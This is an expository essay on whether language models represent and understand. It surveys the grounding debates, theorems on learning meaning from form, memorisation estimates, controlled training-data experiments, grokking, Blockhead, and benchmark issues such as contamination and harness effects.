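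*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) combines the two replies. It proposes that if a model's states refer at all, they do so because people's practice of referring has left relational traces in language, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

### Can training select for tracking the world?

Theories that base content on function raise their own difficulty. Pre-training can give a state the function of tracking whether a noun is singular or plural, because that is a feature of the text. But Paris and uranium are not features of the text, and Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin for the worry that next-token prediction, on the face of it, cannot give internal states the function of tracking things outside language.

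Many people have written, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model reduces its error by predicting this claim wherever people tend to make it. Training rewards predicting what people write, so the facts matter only to the extent that they influence the writing.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, requires two things for referential grounding: internal states that carry information about the world through causal links to it, and a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying it. Text provides the information, if indirectly. For the selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière turn mainly to post-training:

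1. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict how people rank a model's answers, partly by factual accuracy.
2. Further training changes the language model's weights so that it gives answers that the reward model scores highly.
3. Internal states that carry information about the facts help to produce such answers, so they persist *because* they carry it.
4. Carrying that information becomes their function.

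The argument is weakest in linking accuracy to approval, because people can only reward what they believe is accurate, and the reward model only approximates their judgments. If the raters share a false belief, an answer that repeats it scores as well as a true one, so one could say that training selects for tracking what raters accept. Function-based theories face a similar problem with the frog, whose detector helped its ancestors by responding to flies, or perhaps to anything small, dark and moving. A principled way to choose between those descriptions may also help with raters. Without one, the argument shows that post-training *can* select for tracking the world, but not how often it does.

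The argument also makes content depend on history so heavily that some will find it hard to accept. Suppose a state formed during pre-training, and post-training preserved it because it helped the model answer accurately. The activations might be identical before and after post-training, but on this argument only the later state would have the function of tracking the world. Measuring the activations alone could not reveal this difference.

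Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objected that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until they work, and asked why a controller's internal states don't represent the world too. A defender of the theory could accept that some of them do. Coelho Mollo and Millière insist that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything. Representation would then require less than many people expected, and finding it in a language model would be less significant.

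Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best case is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game, as Othello-GPT did. The legal moves depend on the position on the board, so tracking the position is an excellent way to predict them. The case is weaker for ordinary text, because the next word also depends on the author's style, purpose and mistakes.

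On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. If engineers attach a language model to a robot merely to translate instructions into commands, the model's states gain no new function. They do gain one if training rewards the states that help a robot act successfully, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think may happen in recent models that learn from images, language and movement together.

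### What can be learned from form alone

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned part of this dispute into mathematics. They set aside whether a system that receives only text can connect words to the world, and ask whether it can at least *emulate* meaning. Roughly, this requires the system to give each expression an internal code from which one can always tell whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner may consult an oracle:

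ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if expressions e and e′ have the same value in context κ, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle stands for the clues that text contains about meaning. Programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3" and expect them to pass, and people are more likely to write "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" if it is true. Real text provides such clues irregularly, so the oracle provides more of them than any corpus does.

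The positive result concerns strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the target expression, and uses the position of the first match as the target's code. "2+6", "4+4" and "8" all receive the same code because they have the same first match. The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the target expression itself.

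The negative result concerns a family of languages that differ only in the value of a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to determine whether "n is less than M" always has the same value as "true". Suppose M is infinite and the learner tests values of n up to 1,000. The two expressions match every time, but they would also match if M were 1,001, so the learner assigns the same codes in both cases. For n = 1,001 the expressions match in the first language and differ in the second, so the codes must be wrong for at least one of them. The same problem arises after any finite number of tests, because a finite M larger than every n tested would give the same results as an infinite M.

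This limit on what assertions can teach is real but narrow. It applies because emulation requires a correct answer for every n, however large. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions. A person with only the same finite set of answers would also fail, so the limit is not specific to networks that predict text. Merrill and colleagues say they have not proved anything about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder, if anything, than code.

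The positive result doesn't apply to English either. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves that natural language is not strongly transparent, because in some contexts swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. For example, Lois Lane may believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can. However, strong transparency is a sufficient condition for the positive result, and a weaker condition might also be enough.

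Merrill and colleagues extend the positive result from sameness of value to other relations, including entailment, which holds when one sentence cannot be true without another's being true. Entailment may also affect the probabilities of sentences. Suppose speakers never say what they believe to be false and seldom say what adds nothing. After "Rex is a dog" they would never add "Rex is a cat", and they would add "Rex is an animal" about as rarely as they would repeat themselves. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022 that, if speakers follow such principles, one can recover entailments from the probabilities of an *ideal* language model, which has learned the distribution of their sentences perfectly. Actual models have not learned the distribution perfectly, and people sometimes break these principles by repeating themselves for emphasis. The result also shows only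 that an observer could extract the entailments from the probabilities, and the model itself might not use them.

None of these theorems shows whether the learner's codes are about anything. In the arithmetic example, the code for "8" is a position in a list of strings. A conceptual role theorist could argue that the codes begin to have meaning because they mirror the relations between numbers. Harnad could reply that the codes are like entries in a well-organised dictionary, where symbols are defined only by other symbols.

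### The same fact, opposite verdicts

Which evidence matters therefore depends on what one takes meaning to be:

| Source of meaning | What one would examine |
|---|---|
| Contact through the senses | Links between words and sensory representations |
| Inherited reference | The origin of the training text, and the conditions for joining a linguistic community |
| Conceptual role | The inferences a model makes, and the relations among its internal states |
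| Function | Which states training selected, and what they were selected for tracking |

Suppose a model learned to use "elm" during pre-training solely by adjusting its predictions to what people had written. Putnam argued that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms by deferring to people who can. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin has argued that a language model shows the right kind of deference simply by adjusting its use of words to human usage. On that view, the model's dependence on what people wrote is a reason to think that its concept matches ours and that its "elm" is about elms. On a function-based theory, the same dependence is a reason to think that the model's states have the function of tracking how people use the word, and that none of them represents a tree. People who hold these two views could therefore agree on every detail of the training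 and every activation in the network, and still disagree about whether the model's "elm" is about elms.

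## Training data and model size: experiments that control what a model has seen

The architecture and the objective only partly determine what a model learns, because developers can train the same network to predict the next token of a cookbook or of most of the internet. A model may favour "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" only because its training text contained that wording many times. To test for this, researchers can work out how much text the model can store, or they can control the training text and test the model on something they left out.

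### How much a model can memorise

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every remark in a huge table of prepared replies. Most philosophers agree that this machine, now known as Blockhead, would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the worry that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis and asking what evidence would refute it. The worry is reasonable because neural networks can learn randomly assigned labels for millions of data points, even though there is no rule to find.

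In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Recording one token takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence takes 704 bits. A model that has stored a sequence predicts each token with near certainty, so someone who has the model needs almost no further bits to record the sequence. The number of bits saved measures memorisation alone, because random sequences contain no patterns that could help with prediction.

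As the training sets grew, the number of saved bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 of these sequences. We can apply this figure to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits

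15 trillion tokens ÷ 29 billion bits ≈ 520 tokens per bit

Even if each token took up just one bit, the model could store only about a five-hundredth of its training text.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to one with 8 billion is an extrapolation. Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when they met each fact 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when they met it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels. We can reject the look-up table without these estimates, because a file can't hold more information than its length in bits. Llama 3 8B takes up about 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits, which is one bit for every 59 training tokens.

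This rules out a literal table of the training text, but the model may still have stored some passages word for word, and a particular test sentence may be among them. A model can also reproduce a passage without having memorised it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough web text, with the duplicates removed, the models completed passages from the training set about as often as passages they had never seen. The passages they completed successfully were easy to predict anyway.

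A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, meaning that a model blends stored examples similar to the case at hand and fails when its training text contained nothing similar. Millière and Buckner agree that models often fail when someone changes the wording of a task slightly. But the view is hard to assess until we know what counts as similar. "The keys to the cabinet" shares nearly all its words with "The key to the cabinet", but it has a plural subject, like "The dogs near the fence". If a model treats it like the phrase about dogs when predicting a verb, the two phrases must have some internal state in common, and that state would be a good candidate for a representation of number. Interpolation is therefore an alternative to representation only if the similarities are superficial, and one way to test this is to control which examples the model is trained on.

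### Learning without direct examples

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Never having heard the second sentence can't be enough to explain why they reject it, since most have never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, and they accept that. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) asked whether a language model could learn such exceptions from text, and from what evidence.

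Researchers trained transformers on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker has encountered by adolescence, and measured how much less probable sentences became when put in the passive. Across 28 verbs, this drop correlated strongly with the drop in human ratings (r = 0.91). A simple model that predicts each word from the previous two did worse (r = 0.68), so counts of short word sequences explain only part of the result. Memorised test sentences don't explain it, because only one of them, "The journey lasted three days", occurred in the training text. The correlation was much weaker for a larger set of verbs from an earlier study (r = 0.42), though the human ratings in that study were also less consistent.

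Leong and Linzen then edited the training text and trained new models on each version:

- *Frequency.* They deleted nearly all the passive uses of "drop", leaving 18 of 1,146, so that "drop" was as rare in the passive, relative to the active, as "last". The new models penalised the passive of "drop" more heavily. The same happened with all twelve pairs of verbs they tried, but the edited verb seldom became as bad in the passive as the verb it was matched to.
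- *Meaning.* Some linguists think a verb can be passive if its object undergoes a change. Leong and Linzen therefore put verbs like "last" into sentences about dropping and hitting things, such as "The pilot lasted it into the water". This made the passive more acceptable for "cost" and "resemble", but not consistently for "last".
- *An invented verb.* They added a new verb that occurred only in active sentences, up to 2,000 times. The more often it occurred, the more the models penalised its passive.

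Leong and Linzen conclude that frequency and meaning both contribute, but the evidence for frequency is much firmer. With the invented verb, the effect of meaning was barely significant (p = 0.049) and ran opposite to their prediction. The frequency result alone still challenges the simple view that models just store examples. The models learned from a form being missing even though the verb was common, and no single sentence in the training text contains that information.

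Experiments that delete sentences from the training text depend on a filter to find those sentences. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, review several studies that control the training text. In one, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", and the models still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. Oba and colleagues instead inserted invented words, and models learned a word's gender from direct evidence, such as "*wug* loves herself", but not from sentences in which another noun intervened, such as "*wug* helping the child loves herself". Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether the positive results reflect real generalisation or leftover word patterns that keep accuracy a little above chance. Filters can also miss examples they should remove. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traced which training sentences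 had most influenced a model's predictions about various grammatical phenomena. Some of the supposedly indirect evidence for agreement between determiners and nouns consisted of phrases like "those products", which the filter had missed because "products" was not on its list of nouns.

An artificial dataset avoids this problem. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving the *first* auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the *main* verb's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule), and every question in training fitted both rules. On the test sentences, the two rules produce different questions. From "My walrus who doesn't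 sing does move", the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks of this kind, including one on subject-verb agreement. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every token of both the statement and the question, consistently favoured the hierarchical rule. Its average score was about 75% on two of the tasks and higher on the others. Among runs that differed only in their random seeds, some reached 100% and others fell well short. Objectives that scored only the question, or only the choice of auxiliary, often led to the linear rule or something close to it. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler account of the data once a network has to model whole sentences. In these experiments,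 next-token prediction was the objective that most reliably led networks away from a shallow pattern, although critics cite it as a reason to expect such patterns.

### What follows about how children learn

Questions like these are the classic example in the poverty of the stimulus argument, which goes back to Noam Chomsky. The sentences that children hear are compatible with many grammars. By one estimate, fewer than one in a thousand would show a child that the linear rule for questions is wrong, and adults rarely correct the mistake. Yet children reliably arrive at the hierarchical rule. According to the argument, a general-purpose learner would have no sound basis for choosing that rule, so children must have innate constraints specific to language.

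As Millière and Buckner point out, large language models don't refute this claim, because they learn from written text and code, and their training data contains orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. Their success does count against the stronger claim that syntax can't be learned from data even in principle. Ahuja and colleagues' small transformers don't refute the weaker claim either, since they were trained on a hundred thousand artificial examples about animals.

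In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with children fairer by training models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, the range of common estimates for what children hear by the age of five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They tested four phenomena that linguists often use in the argument. One is that "want to" can't shrink to "wanna" in every question: "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not. The neural models did better than chance after only 10 million words, but as the amount of text grew, they improved less efficiently than children do. Building in three kinds of bias that might help a learner improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four phenomena.

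The above-chance scores weaken the argument that, because the evidence is sparse, only innate syntax could explain how children learn the rule. They don't show that children learn it without innate syntax, because two learners can reach the same rule by different routes, and the difference in efficiency between children and networks is some reason to think they do. That difference isn't evidence against a network having a state that tracks the main verb of a sentence, however much text the network needed to form one.

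### New combinations of familiar parts

Other artificial datasets test whether a network can recombine what it has learned. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen introduced in 2020, it translates English sentences into logical formulas. Both datasets withhold certain combinations from training and test the network on them.

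Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of success on such tests. Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a known structure where it has not occurred before, such as putting a noun in object position after seeing it only as a subject. Standard transformers did this almost perfectly. Structural generalisation means handling a structure absent from training, such as a longer chain of prepositional phrases ("the cake on the plate on the table in the kitchen"), or a prepositional phrase attached to a subject when training had attached them only to objects. Standard transformers failed at this almost completely.

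Wu and colleagues later traced part of this failure to the way the benchmark was written. If prepositional phrases attach only to objects in the training data, they also occur only late in the sentence, and nothing in the data shows a network that this position is an accident. When researchers rewrote the training data to break such correlations without changing what the sentences meant, the same kind of transformer did significantly better. A low score on the original test is therefore weaker evidence about transformers than people had assumed, and it gives less support than it seemed to for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks without a symbolic architecture would not be systematic. The improved scores still don't show that transformers have mastered new structures in general.

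In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed the training instead, using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They randomly generated many small artificial languages and trained a transformer to work out each language's rules from a few examples. The network was as accurate as people on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it fails on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than its training tasks included, and that its success depends on which labels go with which meanings.

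The critics' examples count against the claim that the network follows a general rule. Someone who can do a thing three times on request seldom has trouble doing it four times, even though people are not perfectly systematic either. The experiment shows that a standard transformer can become much more systematic when the training tasks reward it. Because the experiment used artificial languages, it doesn't show whether ordinary text rewards being systematic enough to have the same effect.

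### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A larger model can memorise more, so an improvement with size may come from memorisation alone. Some researchers thought the shape of the improvement was more informative. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, and which could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A sudden jump from near zero suggests that the larger model has acquired something new, such as a method for arithmetic.

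Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
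| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. If researchers report results only for whole answers, gradual improvement looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability.

The stricter score is defensible because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and the jump is real for a person who needs the answer. But that jump isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The smooth curve doesn't show what happens inside either, since accuracy per digit could rise because larger models have memorised more sums or because they carry out a general procedure more reliably.

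Researchers also use "emergent" for any ability, such as translation, that next-token prediction training produces without anyone aiming for it. Millière and Buckner note a doubt about this usage too, since people can often trace the ability back to the training text. A model that produces plausible chess moves is less surprising if its training text included thousands of chess games. But knowing where an ability came from doesn't tell us how the model exercises it.

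### One dataset, two solutions

In a phenomenon called grokking, a network soon fits its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A small transformer trained on about a third of them soon gets all of those right and nearly all of the others wrong. Many thousands of training steps later, it gets the others right too.

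In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network turns each number into an angle, like a position on a dial, and combines the two angles by rotation. They also found that this mechanism grew gradually while the score on new sums stayed low, and that the score jumped only as the network lost its memorised answers. So a jump in score can follow from a gradual change even when it is not just an effect of scoring. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that when networks grok, their internal complexity often falls just as they begin to generalise, which suggests that a simpler solution has replaced the stored cases.

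The network has the same architecture, size, objective and training data early and late in training, and at both stages it gets every training sum right. Early on it does this by memorising the answers, but later it computes them. Large language models may not go through the same transition, because the small network sees the same few thousand sums over and over, and developers don't usually train models on internet text that way.

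Ahuja and colleagues found a similar but less clear-cut result with sentences. They took networks at different stages of training on the question task and switched off some of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, without changing any weights. After about 9,000 steps, the full network chose the right auxiliary in only 5% of the test sentences where the two rules give different answers, but with certain heads switched off, the remaining subnetwork chose correctly in all of them. Another subnetwork, with a different selection of heads, followed the linear rule perfectly. Both could still be found for most of the rest of training, even as the full network's answers moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither subnetwork in networks with random weights, so the procedure had not simply created them. When the researchers added training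 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, the linear subnetwork never formed.

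## Behaviour: benchmarks and controlled tests

The network trained on modular addition answered its training sums correctly both before and after it learned a general method, so only its answers to new sums could distinguish the two stages. Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary look-up table, is an extreme case because no question would reveal that it was looking up its answers.

### How Blockhead works

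In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, then store in a machine the ones in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply from the judge, it searches again using the whole conversation so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every remark in advance.

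Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone says. If a machine can have that capacity without being intelligent, then whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. In Block's chess example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own ability.

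Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a conversation contains a hundred of them, so the table would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument only requires the table to be logically possible, because any logically possible counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence *is*. But the table's size is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT is such a machine, since a real model can't store even its own training text.

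Block also suggests a smaller machine that combines a few stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning a patient's keywords into questions. This hybrid is the more realistic worry about language models, because a model could pass a particular test with some memorised answers and a few rules of thumb, even though neither would get it through every possible test.

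An intelligent system could still work differently from people. Block imagines Martians whose psychology differs from ours in many respects, and thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. Behaviour can still be evidence of what goes on inside a system, and the strength of that evidence depends on how easily something else could have produced the same behaviour.

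### Benchmarks and experiments

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how a model gets its answers. A controlled experiment changes one feature of a problem, keeps the rest the same and measures how the answers change, so it can distinguish between explanations that predict the same benchmark score.

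In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He was usually right, so he would have done well on a benchmark. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves, and he nearly always failed. He had been responding to small, unintended changes in the questioner's posture. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) urges researchers who study cognition in AI to learn from research on animals, which has a long history of such mistakes.

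Linguists design similar experiments with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single feature, making one grammatical and the other not. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" form such a pair. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" a probability of 0.05. "Are" then has 80% of the two verbs' combined probability.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, because the model might favour "are" for some reason unrelated to the subject. Varying both nouns helps. In this table, which uses invented numbers, model A is the one just described and model B follows a different rule:

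| Beginning | A: P("are") | A: P("is") | A: share of "are" | B: share of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 4% | 5% |
| The key to the cabinets | 0.06 | 0.19 | 24% | 90% |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 10% |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.24 | 0.01 | 96% | 95% |

Making the subject plural raises model A's share by 76 points when the other noun is "cabinet" and by 72 when it is "cabinets". Making the other noun plural raises it by only 20 points when the subject is singular and 16 when it is plural. Model A therefore makes the verb agree mainly with the subject, although the noun next to the verb has a small effect. Model B makes the verb agree with the noun next to it.

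Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor. Its grammatical number differs from the subject's, so the two models make different predictions. When both nouns are singular or both are plural, the models make nearly the same predictions. If nine out of ten sentences in a benchmark were like that, model B would score about 90% on it using the wrong rule.

Even with the attractor, the model could still choose the right verb by matching it to the first noun or by having memorised the phrase. The experiment therefore also needs sentences beginning "Beside the cabinets the key", where the first noun isn't the subject, and unusual combinations of nouns, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. Each of these conditions rules out an alternative explanation, but researchers can only design them for explanations they have already thought of.

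### Success without competence

A model can score well on a benchmark without the competence being tested if the questions, or close copies of them, were in its training text. This is called contamination. Millière and Buckner compare a contaminated model to a student who finds the answer key on the internet. Contamination affects prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real faults in software. An audit released by OpenAI in February 2026 found that some of the benchmark's problems were in the training data of leading models, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

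The audit also found that some of the automatic tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had this fault. Because faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, it is unclear whether scores are too high or too low overall. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

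New questions don't appear word for word in a model's training data, but their plots may still be familiar. This is a concern for tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a standard test for children, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and someone finds the bag but doesn't look inside. A child passes by answering that this person expects chocolate.

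*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Michal Kosinski, 2024) tested models on 40 newly written tasks. Each task contained a false-belief story, three control stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight stories right to pass. The oldest models passed none of the tasks, two versions of GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

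Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one version the bag is transparent, so the person who finds it can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believes it contains chocolate. We would expect this mistake if the model had only learned how these stories usually end, but not if it worked out beliefs from what people can see. GPT-3.5 also failed most of Kosinski's tasks, and we can't infer from its answers how GPT-4 or the much stronger models of 2026 would respond.

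Such failures can become outdated quickly. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, mention that an early GPT model had a 1% success rate on Blocks World, a planning test that involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues reported 97.8% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, leaving the logic unchanged, the score fell to 52.8%. The drop suggests that o1-preview relied partly on familiar wording. But random moves would hardly ever solve the disguised problems, so familiar wording can't explain all of its success.

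### Failure without incompetence

An altered problem can also make a model look less capable than it is. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat too small to take them all. Cappelen and Dever discuss a version in which everything fits in the boat. ChatGPT still gave a complicated series of crossings, but when they told it to read carefully and not to assume the puzzle was familiar, it put everything in the boat. A sceptic would say that the first answer showed ChatGPT was repeating a memorised solution. Cappelen and Dever compare it to an inattentive student who answers the question he expected.

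We could test these explanations by adding the same warning to the original puzzle. If the model then put everything in the small boat, the warning would only have pushed it towards a simpler answer. If it kept the series of crossings for the small boat and dropped them only for the large one, its answer would depend on the size of the boat, as it should.

Models sometimes fail a test because of task demands, which are requirements unrelated to the capacity the test is meant to measure. Earlier researchers had concluded that language models handle agreement less reliably than people in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) that the people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. Given a short prompt with much less content than the human training, large models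 did better than the people. The prompt may have taught the models the task, but practice may also have taught it to the people.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues found one misleadingly low score and one misleadingly high score on the same test. In one story, a woman has just put up new curtains, and a visiting friend calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The question is whether the friend knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 did badly on such questions, and Meta's Llama 2 did better than people. But when the researchers asked whether it was more *likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. Its earlier errors came from not committing to an answer that the story didn't state. Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know even when the story suggested otherwise, so its high score wasn't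 evidence that it understood the situation.

People make systematic errors too. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is an invalid argument, but its true conclusion makes it tempting. Psychologists call this influence of belief on reasoning a content effect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models from 2022 and 2023 on arguments that had the same logical form but different subject matter. Both did better when the logically correct answer agreed with their prior beliefs. This error doesn't by itself show that the models can't reason, because people make it too. It also doesn't show that models reason the way people do, because they could have acquired the bias from the human-written text they were trained on.

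Two models can differ even when both score close to zero. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. They then gave both the same further training, which rewarded correct answers. In their best runs, one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The second was evidently much closer to being able to solve the problems, although its initial score did not show this.

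Rewards for correct answers might have taught the models something new, so Mao and colleagues also tried rewards assigned at random. They trained two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. In the best of 16 runs, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%, and the earlier one from 2.5% to 9.5%. These figures are generous, because picking out the best run requires knowing the right answers. On average, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one.

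### Two scores on the same day

A score also depends on the software around the model. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a set of small interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. To play, a model needs a harness, a program that gives it the state of the game, records earlier moves and carries out the model's moves.

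On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of the game.

Neither number is the model's definitive score. We could regard the standard harness as a task demand that kept Astra from showing what it can do, or we could credit part of the higher score to the better record, which helped Astra as a notebook helps someone with a poor memory. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers. To find out what the model represents, we would need to distinguish what it keeps track of in its activations from what it reads back from the record, and we can't do that from either score.

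Errors in the test itself can matter as much. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in the whole collection and released a corrected version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the only problem that no model had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the corrections may explain part of the difference, though surely not most of it.

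A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Saturation refutes predictions that models would do badly on the benchmark. Anyone who claimed in 2025 that no language model would solve these problems was wrong, and redefining the claim afterwards doesn't change that. If the answers weren't in the training text, Astra's score also rules out the simplest Blockhead explanation, that the model looked them up.

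A benchmark score doesn't show which internal states produced the answers. Fewer systems can solve a hard problem, but there may still be several ways to solve it. A model might find a proof by representing the relevant mathematical objects, or by trying many known techniques and checking the results. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, the scores also show almost nothing about how the models differ. The examples in the table about keys and cabinets are far easier than FrontierMath problems, but they show more about what a model's choice of verb depends on.

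### Is behaviour enough?

Most people who argue about the minds of language models consider one mental capacity at a time. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) names Cappelen and Dever as an exception, because they argue for nearly all of them at once. Their argument has two premises:

1. We can observe that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. For example, it tells us that Paris is the capital of France.
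2. Mental capacities come in a network. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, whatever knows things has beliefs, and whatever answers questions performs actions and so has intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They don't claim that it is conscious, a question they set aside.

Critics usually reject the first premise and want a theory of understanding before they grant that a model understands anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that inquiry seldom starts with such a theory. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and we find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. They add that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate they would put at well over 99%, and that ELIZA fooled some people only briefly.

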